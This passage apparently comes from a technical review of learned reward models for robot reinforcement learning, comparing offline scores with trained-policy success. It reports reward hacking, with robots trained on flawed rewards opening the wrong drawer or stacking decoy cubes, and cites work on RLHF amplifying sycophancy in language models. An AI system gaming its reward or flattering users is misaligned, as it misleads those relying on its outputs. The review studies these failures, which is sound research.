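| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed runs added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Including failed runs helped, as Tian and colleagues would predict, but the larger gain in tau, from 0.31 to 0.54, came from comparisons built without any failed runs. The scarcity of failed runs is therefore only part of the problem, and much depends on how the model learns from successful ones.

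Failed runs brought the larger gain in a simulated test, where tau rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons and to 0.92 with failures. However, Liang and colleagues had made both the training and test failures by adding random noise to the actions of successful demonstrations. A model that learns from one kind of failure should do well on more of the same kind, but real robots fail in more varied ways.

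### Good scores that hide poor rankings

The ranking improves greatly across the three rows of the table above, but the value-order correlation barely changes. The mismatch is more extreme for individual robots. On one set of runs from a Franka arm, the progress-only version had a correlation of 0.91 but a tau of 0.08, which means it ordered about 54% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. On a two-armed Trossen robot, its correlation was only 0.20 but its tau was 0.33, so a higher correlation did not always come with a better ranking.

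The correlation can even favour the wrong model. Liang and colleagues further trained the original Qwen3-VL on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot failures, corrections and successes, and compared it with a Robometer that had no extra training on that collection. Qwen3-VL had the higher correlation, 0.73 against 0.65, but its tau was 0.10 against Robometer's 0.44, so it could hardly tell good runs from bad ones.

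Pairwise accuracy can be just as misleading. Robometer's comparison output was right 97.6% of the time when it compared videos of different tasks, but 82.5% of the time when both videos showed the same task done with different success. On a test with nine different-task pairs for every same-task pair, its accuracy would be 96%, although it would still get more than one in six of the same-task pairs wrong. Same-task pairs matter more for a robot that practises a single task. Accuracy on either kind of pair also mostly measures the comparison output, while the policy receives the progress score.

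Robometer ranked the frames of one suboptimal run better than RoboReward did. The robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's score rose during the approach and fell sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, though, because Lee and colleagues designed it to score finished runs, and Liang and colleagues obtained its frame-by-frame scores by running it separately on each frame.

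### A benchmark for scoring finished runs

RoboReward does well on its own benchmark, RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 videos scored from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on it and measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 |
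| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The overall figure weights 23 datasets equally, so RoboArena counts for only one twenty-third of it, although it supplies 1,000 of the videos and is the main source of genuine failures. The other datasets consist of demonstrations, with instructions changed or endings cut off to create the lower scores. A model can therefore do very well overall without being good at recognising real robot failures.

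GPT-5 mini may also have an advantage. One person checked each test example and discarded it if the label seemed wrong, but could see GPT-5 mini's explanation of whether the label was right. This could have favoured labels that GPT-5 mini agreed with. On RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL, the model from which Lee and colleagues built RoboReward.

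Results vary widely between datasets. The larger RoboReward model had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place runs and 1.39 on a set with two-armed robots. On three of the 23 datasets, including the two-armed set, it did worse than Qwen3-VL did before the reward training.

Models with the same average error can also make very different mistakes. A model that is one point off on two thirds of runs has an average error of 0.67 and might still order most runs sensibly. A model has the same average error if it scores five runs in six perfectly but gives the sixth, a complete failure, the top score of 5 instead of a 1.

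The larger RoboReward model has a much lower benchmark error than the smaller one, but its ranking was slightly worse on Liang and colleagues' unseen scenes, with a tau of 0.47 compared with 0.50. GPT-5 mini, second on the benchmark, had a tau of only 0.19 on those scenes when used with GVL's prompts. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger models' good benchmark results to the benchmark's coarse scale and its focus on the end of the run. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had a benchmark error of 0.75, between those of the two RoboReward models.

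*TrustRoboReward* (August 2026) reports newer results on a related test that uses the same kind of videos. Its scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means no error and each point lost corresponds to an error of 0.04. The larger RoboReward model still leads at scoring single runs, with 77.95 (an error of 0.88) against 75.98 (an error of 0.96) for the best TrustRoboReward model. RoboReward's error was 0.67 on the original benchmark, so the two tests are evidently not interchangeable.

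The models' ranking changes when they compare two runs directly and can also declare a tie. TrustRoboReward gets 83.2% of these comparisons right and RoboReward gets 60.9%, which is unsurprising because RoboReward was never trained on comparisons. It is more worrying that a model's comparisons often contradict its own scores. Across robot runs and answers to questions about the videos, this happened in 44% of cases for the larger RoboReward model and 28% for the smaller TrustRoboReward model. High accuracy in direct comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a model's scores are reliable as rewards.

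The training labels contain the same conflict. GPT-5 mini supplied both scores and comparisons for TrustRoboReward, and in about 20% of pairs the run with the higher score lost the comparison. The method changes the scores as little as possible until none contradicts a comparison. If four runs, ordered from worst to best by the comparisons, have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method averages the middle two to 2.5 and rounds both up to 3. This replaces the reversal with a tie and assumes that the comparison was right.

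### What the false scores look like

Lee and colleagues also examined individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data. In one run, the robot was told to pull a drawer out. The gripper missed the handle and toppled to the right, and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the run 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but the model gave the run a 2. In a third, the robot was told to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. It was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, but the model gave the run a 5.

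Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video. It named the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans, but got the decisive moments wrong. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. For the open drawer, its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle. For the monkey, it described the robot lowering the toy onto the towel.

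Lee and colleagues suspect that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence. If so, it is most likely to overrate failures that look like the start of a success, and a robot learning to open a drawer will produce many of these. Rewarding a missed handle with a 5 would reinforce the miss, and the signal to open the drawer would be weaker if a run that did so got only a 2.

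## Policies trained against a fixed reward model

Luo and colleagues trained policies against Robometer and RoboReward to see whether a robot would learn to exploit errors like these. In their main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A run succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful run counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further out than it started, and as an "other" failure if not. The outcome is determined from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which the reward model is not given.

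The robot uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements over several denoising steps. It does this 75 times per run, each time from new observations. After Luo and colleagues trained it on demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the denoising network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 5,040 practice runs. The frozen Robometer received eight frames of each run and gave one reward at the end, its estimated probability that the task was done.

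Any training that makes the arm pull harder on drawers might also make it open the wrong drawer more often. To rule this out, the researchers trained other policies as a control, using the same method and starting point but with true completion as the reward. True completion is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
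|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control's increase of 1.6 points has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the true change may well be zero. The Robometer and control rows each average five training runs, and the other two rows each average three. Three further runs with Robometer and three with the control gave similar results. Wrong-object failures increased more in each of the eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight control runs.

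Liang and colleagues' published recipe for training on real robots subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the run once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer runs, the probability exceeded this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It also tended to do so earlier in the wrong-object failures, so those runs ended sooner and accumulated less of the per-step penalty.

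The success figures understate the damage because opening both drawers counts as a success. Over all eight runs, Robometer training raised success by 10.0 points, but in about half of the added successes the robot also pulled out the upper drawer. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 in the control.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the control policies in 10.0%. The gap of 14.2 points between the two trained groups has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain, but all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after Robometer training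 and to 20.0% after control training. The rise after Robometer training is within the margin of error, so the robot trials are stronger evidence for the increase in wrong-object failures than for the increase in success.

### How a good AUROC hid the error

An engineer who tested Robometer on the initial policy's runs would have seen the overall AUROC of 0.850 and could have missed that it was only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. The overall AUROC counts every pair of a success and a failure equally. Each of the 88 successes is paired with all 424 failures, of which 72 are wrong-object failures, so only 17% of the pairs test whether Robometer can distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. Even if it scored every wrong-object failure below every success, the overall AUROC would rise only to 0.93.

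The weights are each failure type's share of all failures, which depends on the policy, so the same reward model can have a lower overall AUROC after training makes the failures it mis-ranks more common. In a pool of 4,464 drawer runs from later experiments, wrong-object failures made up 46% of all failures, and Robometer's overall AUROC was only 0.60. Its AUROC was 0.95 against other failures but 0.20 against wrong-object failures, so it usually scored wrong-object failures above successes. If wrong-object failures had kept their original 17% share, the same two AUROCs would have given an overall AUROC of 0.82.

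To diagnose Robometer's errors, Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, runs that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for runs that had correctly opened the top one. Robometer's scores evidently reflect whether the task is to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher, with an average of 4.91 compared with 4.83 for the top one.

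### Which outcomes grow

The increase in success needs a separate explanation, since one might expect a reward that can hardly tell two drawers apart to do little good. Luo and colleagues explain it with a known result about training with a KL penalty. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then produces each run τ with a probability proportional to

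π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β)

where r(τ) is the reward of the run. In other words, the best policy produces the same runs as the initial one, but each run's probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity 1/β measures how strongly training optimises the reward. Adding up all runs with the same outcome c gives that outcome's new share:

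p(c) = p₀(c) × (average of e^(r/β) over runs with outcome c) / (average of e^(r/β) over all runs)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if the average weight of its runs is above the average for all runs. When optimisation is weak, the weight e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so an outcome becomes more common at first if its mean reward is above the mean for all runs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs, and shows that the size of the change is proportional to p₀ × (1 − p₀). This reweighting therefore can't produce behaviour that the initial policy never shows, and behaviour that it rarely shows grows slowly at first.

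On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs, which puts other failures at about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both score far above the mean, so both should grow. To see how this develops, suppose for simplicity that every run scores exactly the mean for its outcome. The formula then gives these shares:

| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
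|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 9 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 50 | 85% | 15% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures more than double before they start to decline, even though the reward model scores them below successes throughout. They become more frequent until the average score of all runs reaches their own score of 0.61. By then nearly all the other failures are gone, and only further optimisation replaces wrong-object failures with successes, which score slightly higher. A reward model can thus rank the outcomes correctly on average and still train the robot to open the wrong drawer, because the robot starts out so poor that opening any drawer raises its score.

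Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues also reweighted the 512 actual scores until the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The reweighting predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

The formula was less accurate when the reward was a classifier trained on true outcomes, either alone or multiplied by Robometer's score. It predicted gains in success of 33 and 28 points, about twice the measured gains of 16 points. Luo and colleagues therefore treat it as a rough description when training changes the whole network, because such training can also create new behaviour. The formula still predicted the direction of change correctly, since the classifier scored wrong-object failures below the mean and training on it did not increase them.

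The classifier experiments and some of the Robometer experiments started from a second initial policy, already trained with the help of both reward models. Robometer scored this policy's wrong-object failures higher (0.70) than its successes (0.63), and the mean over all runs was 0.34. Further training with Robometer still raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The researchers compared 2,560 pairs of runs with the same random seed before and after training. In 302 pairs, another type of failure became a success, and in 189, another type of failure became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Both outcomes grew mainly by replacing runs in which the robot had achieved little.

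### When success falls instead

When optimisation is strong, the formula instead predicts that the highest-scoring runs will dominate the weighting, so the most common outcome among them will become the policy's main outcome. With the second initial policy, that outcome was opening the wrong drawer. Among nearly 21,000 runs from this policy and policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

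Luo and colleagues observed this pattern when they froze the policy network and trained only a small selector. The selector chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy to start from, and each sequence tended to lead to a particular kind of behaviour. Training the selector with Robometer raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.78, whereas training the whole network from the same policy had raised it by only 0.06. Over five runs of the experiment, successes fell from 43 to 15 of 224 test runs, and wrong-object failures rose from 41 to 187. Selectors trained on true completion succeeded 173 times, so the 24 sequences included good ones.

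Both experiments used the same underlying policy and reward model, but success rose when the score increased slightly and fell when it increased a lot. The experiments also differ in what training could change, so the size of the score increase may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, they suggest that a rising success rate early in training is poor evidence that more training is safe.

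Wrong-object failures did not always increase, however. The selector experiments covered the drawer task and a stacking task, and also tested LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 combinations of training run and test condition. Robometer caused a clear increase in all five drawer runs, but in none of five stacking runs when the wrong cube was blue and the right one red. LIV showed the opposite pattern, causing a clear increase in all four stacking runs tested with the blue cube but in none of its six drawer runs. For the 26 combinations where the formula gives a prediction, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

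### Predictions made before training

The stacking task is a stricter test because Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance. The robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. Half of the demonstrations that trained the initial policy stacked the decoy, so the policy had not learned which cube to prefer. It chose mainly by position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it mostly went to the same place and stacked the other cube.

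A wrong stack therefore takes the place of a correct one, whereas on the drawer task, wrong-object failures mostly replaced runs in which the robot had achieved little. So it matters here whether Robometer gives higher scores to stacks from the position that holds the decoy. It gave higher scores to stacks from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot had used.

| Placement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after Robometer training |
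|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | Grow | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | Don't grow | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, decoy in second is sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | Don't grow | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. Success rose to 88% and 84% in the two placements where wrong stacks disappeared. Control policies trained on true success stopped making wrong stacks in every placement.

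In the last row of the table, the policy surprisingly stopped stacking the near-red decoy. The decoy stood where Robometer preferred it, exactly as in the first row, so these errors would be expected to grow. However, Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy very low scores, about 0.17 on average in that position. Averaged over both colours, taking the cube in the first position scored higher, and the policy behaved the same way for both colours. Training with the blue decoy therefore kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's error on the near-red one, although the error remained.

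Applying the growth rule also requires some judgment. Most runs of the initial policy stacked nothing and had low scores, so wrong stacks scored above the overall mean in all three placements. Someone using the drawer version of the rule would have predicted growth each time and been wrong twice. The correct predictions depended on knowing that the policy chose by position, which the researchers learned by studying its runs. Since those runs require only the initial policy, the rule can serve as a check before training.

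### A reward that rises while success stays at zero

The more familiar pattern of reward hacking is easier to notice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL classified the task from video as complete, for a reward of 1, or incomplete, for a reward of 0. Across five repetitions, the average reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

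Clips cut from successful demonstrations show why. The model rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6% of those in which it was. The robot would therefore get little reward for finishing the task, but could get a reward at every step it stayed in a state that the model mistook for success. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so a test on such clips would have revealed the problem before training. The lack of any success revealed it afterwards. Luo and colleagues had neither warning when they trained the drawer policy with Robometer.

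In another of Gumbsch and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to pick up a can and put it in the right place. The reward model rewarded every clip of the finished task but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, which gives a decent AUROC of 0.87. The policy trained on its judgments still struggled. The researchers then had a second vision-language model rewrite the instruction, mainly to avoid false rewards. With the new instruction, the reward model rewarded none of the unfinished clips but missed 31.2% of the finished ones. Its AUROC fell slightly to 0.84, yet the policy did much better. This makes sense because a false reward teaches the robot to do something other than the task, while a missed success only withholds a reward.

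### Robometer and RoboReward on a real robot

Liang and colleagues compared the two reward models by training a real robot with each. The robot ran on π₀, a general-purpose policy that they kept frozen. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller network to choose the noise from which π₀ generates the robot's movements. The reward model scored each run and determined when the robot had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene.

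In one task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. It succeeded in 20% of trials at first, and about 40 minutes of training raised this to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. In another task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each percentage comes from 20 trials. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on the bowl task (17 successes against 11) about one time in twelve. The gap on the corn task (14 against 4) is much harder to attribute to chance.

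RoboReward's false successes explain much of the difference. During training, RoboReward declared success 51 times, 45 of them wrongly, often because the robot had moved something other than the bowl. Robometer declared success 18 times and was always right. In the corn task, RoboReward often gave the top score when the corn landed near the pot, which let the robot move on to the lid. After training, the robot dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack. As with the drawer, success on the bowl task rose, from 20% to 55%, even though most of the declared successes were false.

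Liang and colleagues also trained robots on fixed recordings that mixed expert and failed attempts. On two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded about 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. In another experiment, the team used Robometer to choose among candidate runs predicted by a world model, a network that simulates the results of the robot's actions. Success rose from 20% to 70%.

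They state that training with Robometer taught the robot to avoid mistakes such as moving the wrong object, which seems to contradict the drawer result. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score videos of the initial policy on the real cabinet, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and other failures 0.01, so the difference between simulation and reality can't explain the apparent contradiction.

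A better explanation is that some objects are easier to tell apart than others. A bowl looks unlike most of the clutter around it, and the instruction names it with a noun. Robometer's training on wrong instructions should also help it detect when the robot is doing something else. The middle and upper drawers look much the same, the robot opens them with similar motions, and their instructions differ by only one word. The stacking results fit this explanation, because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube but not to stacks of the near-red one. Robometer's advantage over RoboReward on the bowl task therefore doesn't carry over to the drawers, where training with either model increased wrong-object failures by about 11 points.

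This explanation is plausible but untested. Luo and colleagues suggest adding training videos in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene, but did not train a reward model on such videos.

### Familiar states, wrong scores

The reaching policy of Tien and colleagues learned to spin the arm by optimising the learned reward. The drawer policy, by contrast, already opened the wrong drawer in one run in seven before any training on Robometer's reward, and Robometer already scored those runs almost as highly as successes, so training only had to make an existing mistake more common.

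Two measurements support this. The policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from the initial policy, in KL divergence, as those trained on true completion, so greater distance does not explain why they did worse. Robometer also did not get worse at ranking successes above wrong-object failures. With the second initial policy, its AUROC for this comparison was 0.37 before training and 0.40 afterwards.

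Distribution shift may still contribute, because the cabinet could be unlike most scenes in Robometer's training data. In that case, Robometer's scores there were unreliable from the beginning. The experiments show only that the harm can occur without training driving the robot into new states. A penalty for leaving familiar states would therefore slow the increase in wrong-object failures but not reverse it. In the runs from the second initial policy, those failures became more frequent at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from where it started.

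Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues require that the trained policy earn less true reward than the initial one. If the true reward is how far the middle drawer opens, the selector experiments qualify because success fell, but the main drawer experiment doesn't because success rose. A designer who also cares which other drawers the robot opens would judge the main experiment less favourably. That preference would have to be part of the true reward, and the success rate alone would not measure it.

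The evidence on wrong-object failures is causal, because the control differed only in the reward, but it is narrow. It covers two simulated tasks, one of them repeated on a real robot, with one to eight training runs per reward. The partly open upper drawer makes the mistake unusually easy, and half of the stacking demonstrations used the decoy, so the initial policy had already learned to use it. The policies were also specific to one task and still failed in most drawer runs after training. A robot that seldom touches the wrong object would give training fewer such runs to reinforce, and the growth rule implies that its wrong-object failures would increase more slowly at first.

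## Whether a better offline score gives a better policy

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its offline scores, because training a robot on every candidate would take too long. The drawer experiments showed that a reward model with a good overall AUROC can still make a robot open the wrong drawer more often. Offline scores could still be useful if reward models with better scores usually trained better policies. Only a few robot studies have checked this, and their results conflict.

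### Accurate comparisons that did not speed up learning

Nie and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, in simulation. They first trained a vision-language model to predict progress on 2,000 smooth successful runs, using elapsed time as the label. They then trained several copies of this model further, each on different labels. One copy got only more elapsed-time labels. Another also learned to pick the successful run when given one success and one failure at the same task. A third combined elapsed-time labels with comparisons between moments in a single run, such as that the score should be lower after the robot drops a can than before. The extra labels for the second and third copies came from the same 2,559 runs, all of which failed or contained a pause or a setback.

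The researchers then trained policies on four long manipulation tasks. A general-purpose policy stayed frozen while a small network learned corrections to its movements. The simulator gave a reward of 1 for success, and the reward model added the change in predicted progress as a shaping term. The main measure was the success rate averaged over the whole of training, which is higher for a policy that learns sooner. (Nie and colleagues call it AUC, but it has nothing to do with AUROC.)

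| Labels in continued training | Average success over training | Success at the end | Scores that fell after a lasting setback | Range of scores within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 14.9% | 27.1% | – | – |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Elapsed time and success-failure pairs | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Within-run comparisons only | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
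| Elapsed time and within-run comparisons | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |

The copy trained on success-failure pairs ordered 96.3% of 433 held-out pairs correctly, yet policies trained with it learned no faster than policies trained with the copy that lacked this training. Results varied so much across the five training runs per task that the experiment can't rule out an effect of 15 points in either direction. It is therefore only weak evidence that the extra training is useless, but it shows that 96% accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit.

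Within-run comparisons had a clearer effect. Combined with elapsed time, they gave the highest average on all four tasks. Another copy of the reward model, trained on the same mixture of clips without the comparison loss, reached only 19.1%, so the extra footage does not explain the improvement. But each row of the table comes from a single trained reward model, so some of the gap could be due to chance in training.

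Accurate comparisons of whole runs may not help because the shaping reward, γp(next) − p(now), depends only on how predicted progress changes between one moment and the next (every five steps in this experiment). The formula doesn't use the output that compares two runs. As in Robometer, training that output changes the progress scores only through shared weights, and nothing in the training shows when progress was lost. Yet a failed run may go well until its last second, and a successful one may include a drop and a recovery.

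Suppose the robot lifts a can, drops it and leaves it there, and the correct progress values at four successive moments are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that predicts 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 still ranks this run below a successful one that ends at 1. But with γ close to 1, its shaping reward for the drop is about +0.1, when it should be about −0.5.

In this experiment, Nie and colleagues set progress to zero at the end of each run, so the shaping term doesn't change which policy is best. A poor reward model can therefore only affect how fast the robot learns, and the experiment can't reveal the kind of harm seen with the drawers. The effect on learning speed can be large. On ten tasks from the LIBERO-Goal suite, policies reached 66.4% success with the simulator's reward alone but 56.4% when Robometer supplied the shaping, even though the researchers had adapted Robometer with 200 runs from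 that suite. On ten longer tasks, Robometer raised success from 26.8% to 40.9%, but that result varied widely between training runs.

### The right order on too small a scale

The copy trained only on within-run comparisons was the best at lowering its score after a setback, but its policies were the worst. Its scores differed by only 0.002 within a typical run. On one held-out failure, they stayed between 0.0013 and 0.0036 but were correctly lower at 15 of 16 moments after the setback, compared with 2 of 16 for the elapsed-time copy.

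A shaping term that small has almost no influence next to a reward of 1 for success, so the robot should learn about as fast as it would with no reward model. The measured average was lower, 8.3% against 14.9% with no reward model, but the gap is within the noise.

The loss probably explains why the scores collapsed. It has a separate penalty for each of four kinds of event, and three of them vanish or nearly vanish if the model gives every frame the same score close to zero. For a pause, the score only has to stay within 0.02 of its earlier value. When the robot makes no further progress, the score only has to avoid rising. When the robot loses progress and recovers it, the required dip is at most half the earlier score, which is tiny if that score is near zero. Only a loss without recovery requires a fixed drop of 0.1. The gradient also acts on the later score and not on the earlier reference,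 so training mostly pushes scores down. Elapsed-time labels prevent the collapse because they require a score near 1 at the end of a successful run.

Multiplying every score by 0.004 would leave pairwise accuracy, AUROC and Kendall's tau unchanged, but it would shrink the shaping reward by the same factor. Multiplying the collapsed scores by 250 might have made them useful, but Nie and colleagues do not report testing this.

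Their own measure of setbacks also ignores the size of a fall in score, counting any fall as correct. It is also a poor guide to how much a policy will improve. The score fell in 48.6% of setbacks with success-failure pairs and 54.5% with within-run comparisons, a modest difference given that the policies' average success nearly doubled. Even the best reward model in the experiment failed to lower its score in almost half of these checks.

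### Fifteen results from a real robot

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared offline scores with success on a real arm. Their main question was where to get examples of failure for a reward model, and they tried four sources:

- a person guides the arm through a failure by hand, and the arm then replays the movement on camera
- the robot's existing policy attempts the task
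- a person fails at the task with their own hands on video
- a simulated copy of the scene produces scripted failures

They adapted a separate copy of Robometer to each source, then used each copy to help train a robot to lift a lid off a pot, pour out a cup and stack cups. As in Liang and colleagues' experiments, π₀ stayed frozen and training only steered its noise. The reward combined predicted progress with a penalty of 1 per step until a person judged that the robot had succeeded.

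With the original Robometer, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with the lid, 35% with pouring and 5% with the cups, a mean of 40%. The four adapted versions had means between 60% and 73.3%, and the one adapted with hand-guided failures had the highest mean. Each mean covers 60 trials, so the best source's improvement over the original is reasonably convincing, but the order of the four sources could easily be due to chance.

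The cup result is the most striking because the robot had stacked the cups in 9 of 20 trials before any training on the reward, and afterwards it succeeded in only 1 of 20. Chance variation in the test trials is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but one unlucky training run could, since the study describes a single run per condition.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues attribute the fall to Robometer rewarding the scene instead of the task. In a recorded example, some of the cups were already stacked, and Robometer predicted progress of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. That can't be the whole explanation if the two parts of the reward were simply added, because a constant 0.5 would halve the penalty for each step but finishing would still score higher than not finishing. The scores presumably also rose for the wrong movements or failed to rise for the right ones.

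To get offline scores, the researchers collected 250 runs, 50 for each of five tasks, and a person gave each run a credit from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They averaged Robometer's predicted progress over each run and measured how well these averages ranked the runs (Kendall's tau) and separated successes from failures (AUROC). Their fifth research question was whether these scores predict success on the robot. Five reward models and three tasks give 15 results to compare:

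| Offline score | Correlation with robot success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| AUROC | 0.24 | 0.391 |

Neither correlation is statistically significant. With 15 independent results, the 95% interval for the first would run from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the data are consistent with both no relation and a strong one. But the results aren't fully independent, because each reward model appears three times and each task five times. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so part of the variation in success has little to do with the reward. For example, every reward model led to at least 70% success on the lid task.

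The choice of which reward models to test on the robot may have made offline scores look less useful than they are. For each of the three easier-to-collect data sources, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained versions on different amounts of data and tested only the one with the best offline score on the robot. Offline scores varied widely among the other versions. Training on ten of the policy's own attempts per task gave offline scores as good as training on five hand-guided runs, but training on twenty gave worse scores than no adaptation. Simulated failures also improved scores up to ten per task and harmed them at 25 to 30. Larger collections also meant longer training, which may be the real cause of the harm. The researchers didn't use any of these poor versions to train a robot, and leaving them out narrows the range of offline scores, which usually lowers their correlation with policy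 performance.

The 250 runs also came from the policies π₀.₅ and MolmoAct2, not from π₀, the policy that the robot was learning to steer. This makes the test fair to all four sources, but a reward model could rank those two policies' mistakes well and still rank π₀'s poorly.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that offline scores can be used to detect a broken reward but not to reliably rank good ones. The claim about broken rewards rests on a single case, the original Robometer on the cups. It was the only one of the 15 with both a poor offline score and a poor policy.

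### Studies in which better scores went with better policies

Liang and colleagues found closer agreement when they trained policies with the three versions of Robometer from their simulated test. Those versions had taus of 0.63 (progress labels only), 0.74 (comparisons added) and 0.92 (failed runs added). On both tasks used for policy training, policies learned fastest with the third version, averaged over five runs, and needed only a quarter to half as many attempts as with the simulator's success reward alone.

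If tau had no bearing on learning, the version with the highest tau would still be the fastest on both tasks one time in nine. The third version also had the highest value-order correlation and the widest gap between the scores of successes and failures, so the result doesn't show which of the three measures was useful. Liang and colleagues chose the two tasks because a robot can eventually master them with the success reward alone. This makes learning speed easy to compare, but it leaves out tasks where a bad reward might keep the robot from ever succeeding.

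The result seems to conflict with that of Nie and colleagues, who saw no benefit from adding comparisons between successes and failures. One difference is that Robometer also trains on rewound videos, which give its progress output some direct training on local setbacks. Neither study isolates the effect of these videos.

*Grana*, a reward model for tasks with many steps, provides a second case of agreement. Given a written list of steps, it identifies the one the robot is working on, estimates progress within that step and adds credit for the steps before it. With six of nine steps complete and the seventh half done, the score is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the robot then drops the screw it was inserting, the score should fall to 6/9 but no further. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measure the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between these scores and a target curve based on people's notes of when each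 step ended and when something went wrong.

On 50 tasks outside the training data, Grana's RMSE was 0.180 and the best competitor's was 0.227. Cao and colleagues then had four reward models score the same recorded runs and trained policies on the results:

| Task | Success with Grana | Success with the best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a star | 13 of 20 trials | 10 of 20 trials |
| Moving tubes from a box to a rack | 8 of 12 trials | 5 of 12 trials |

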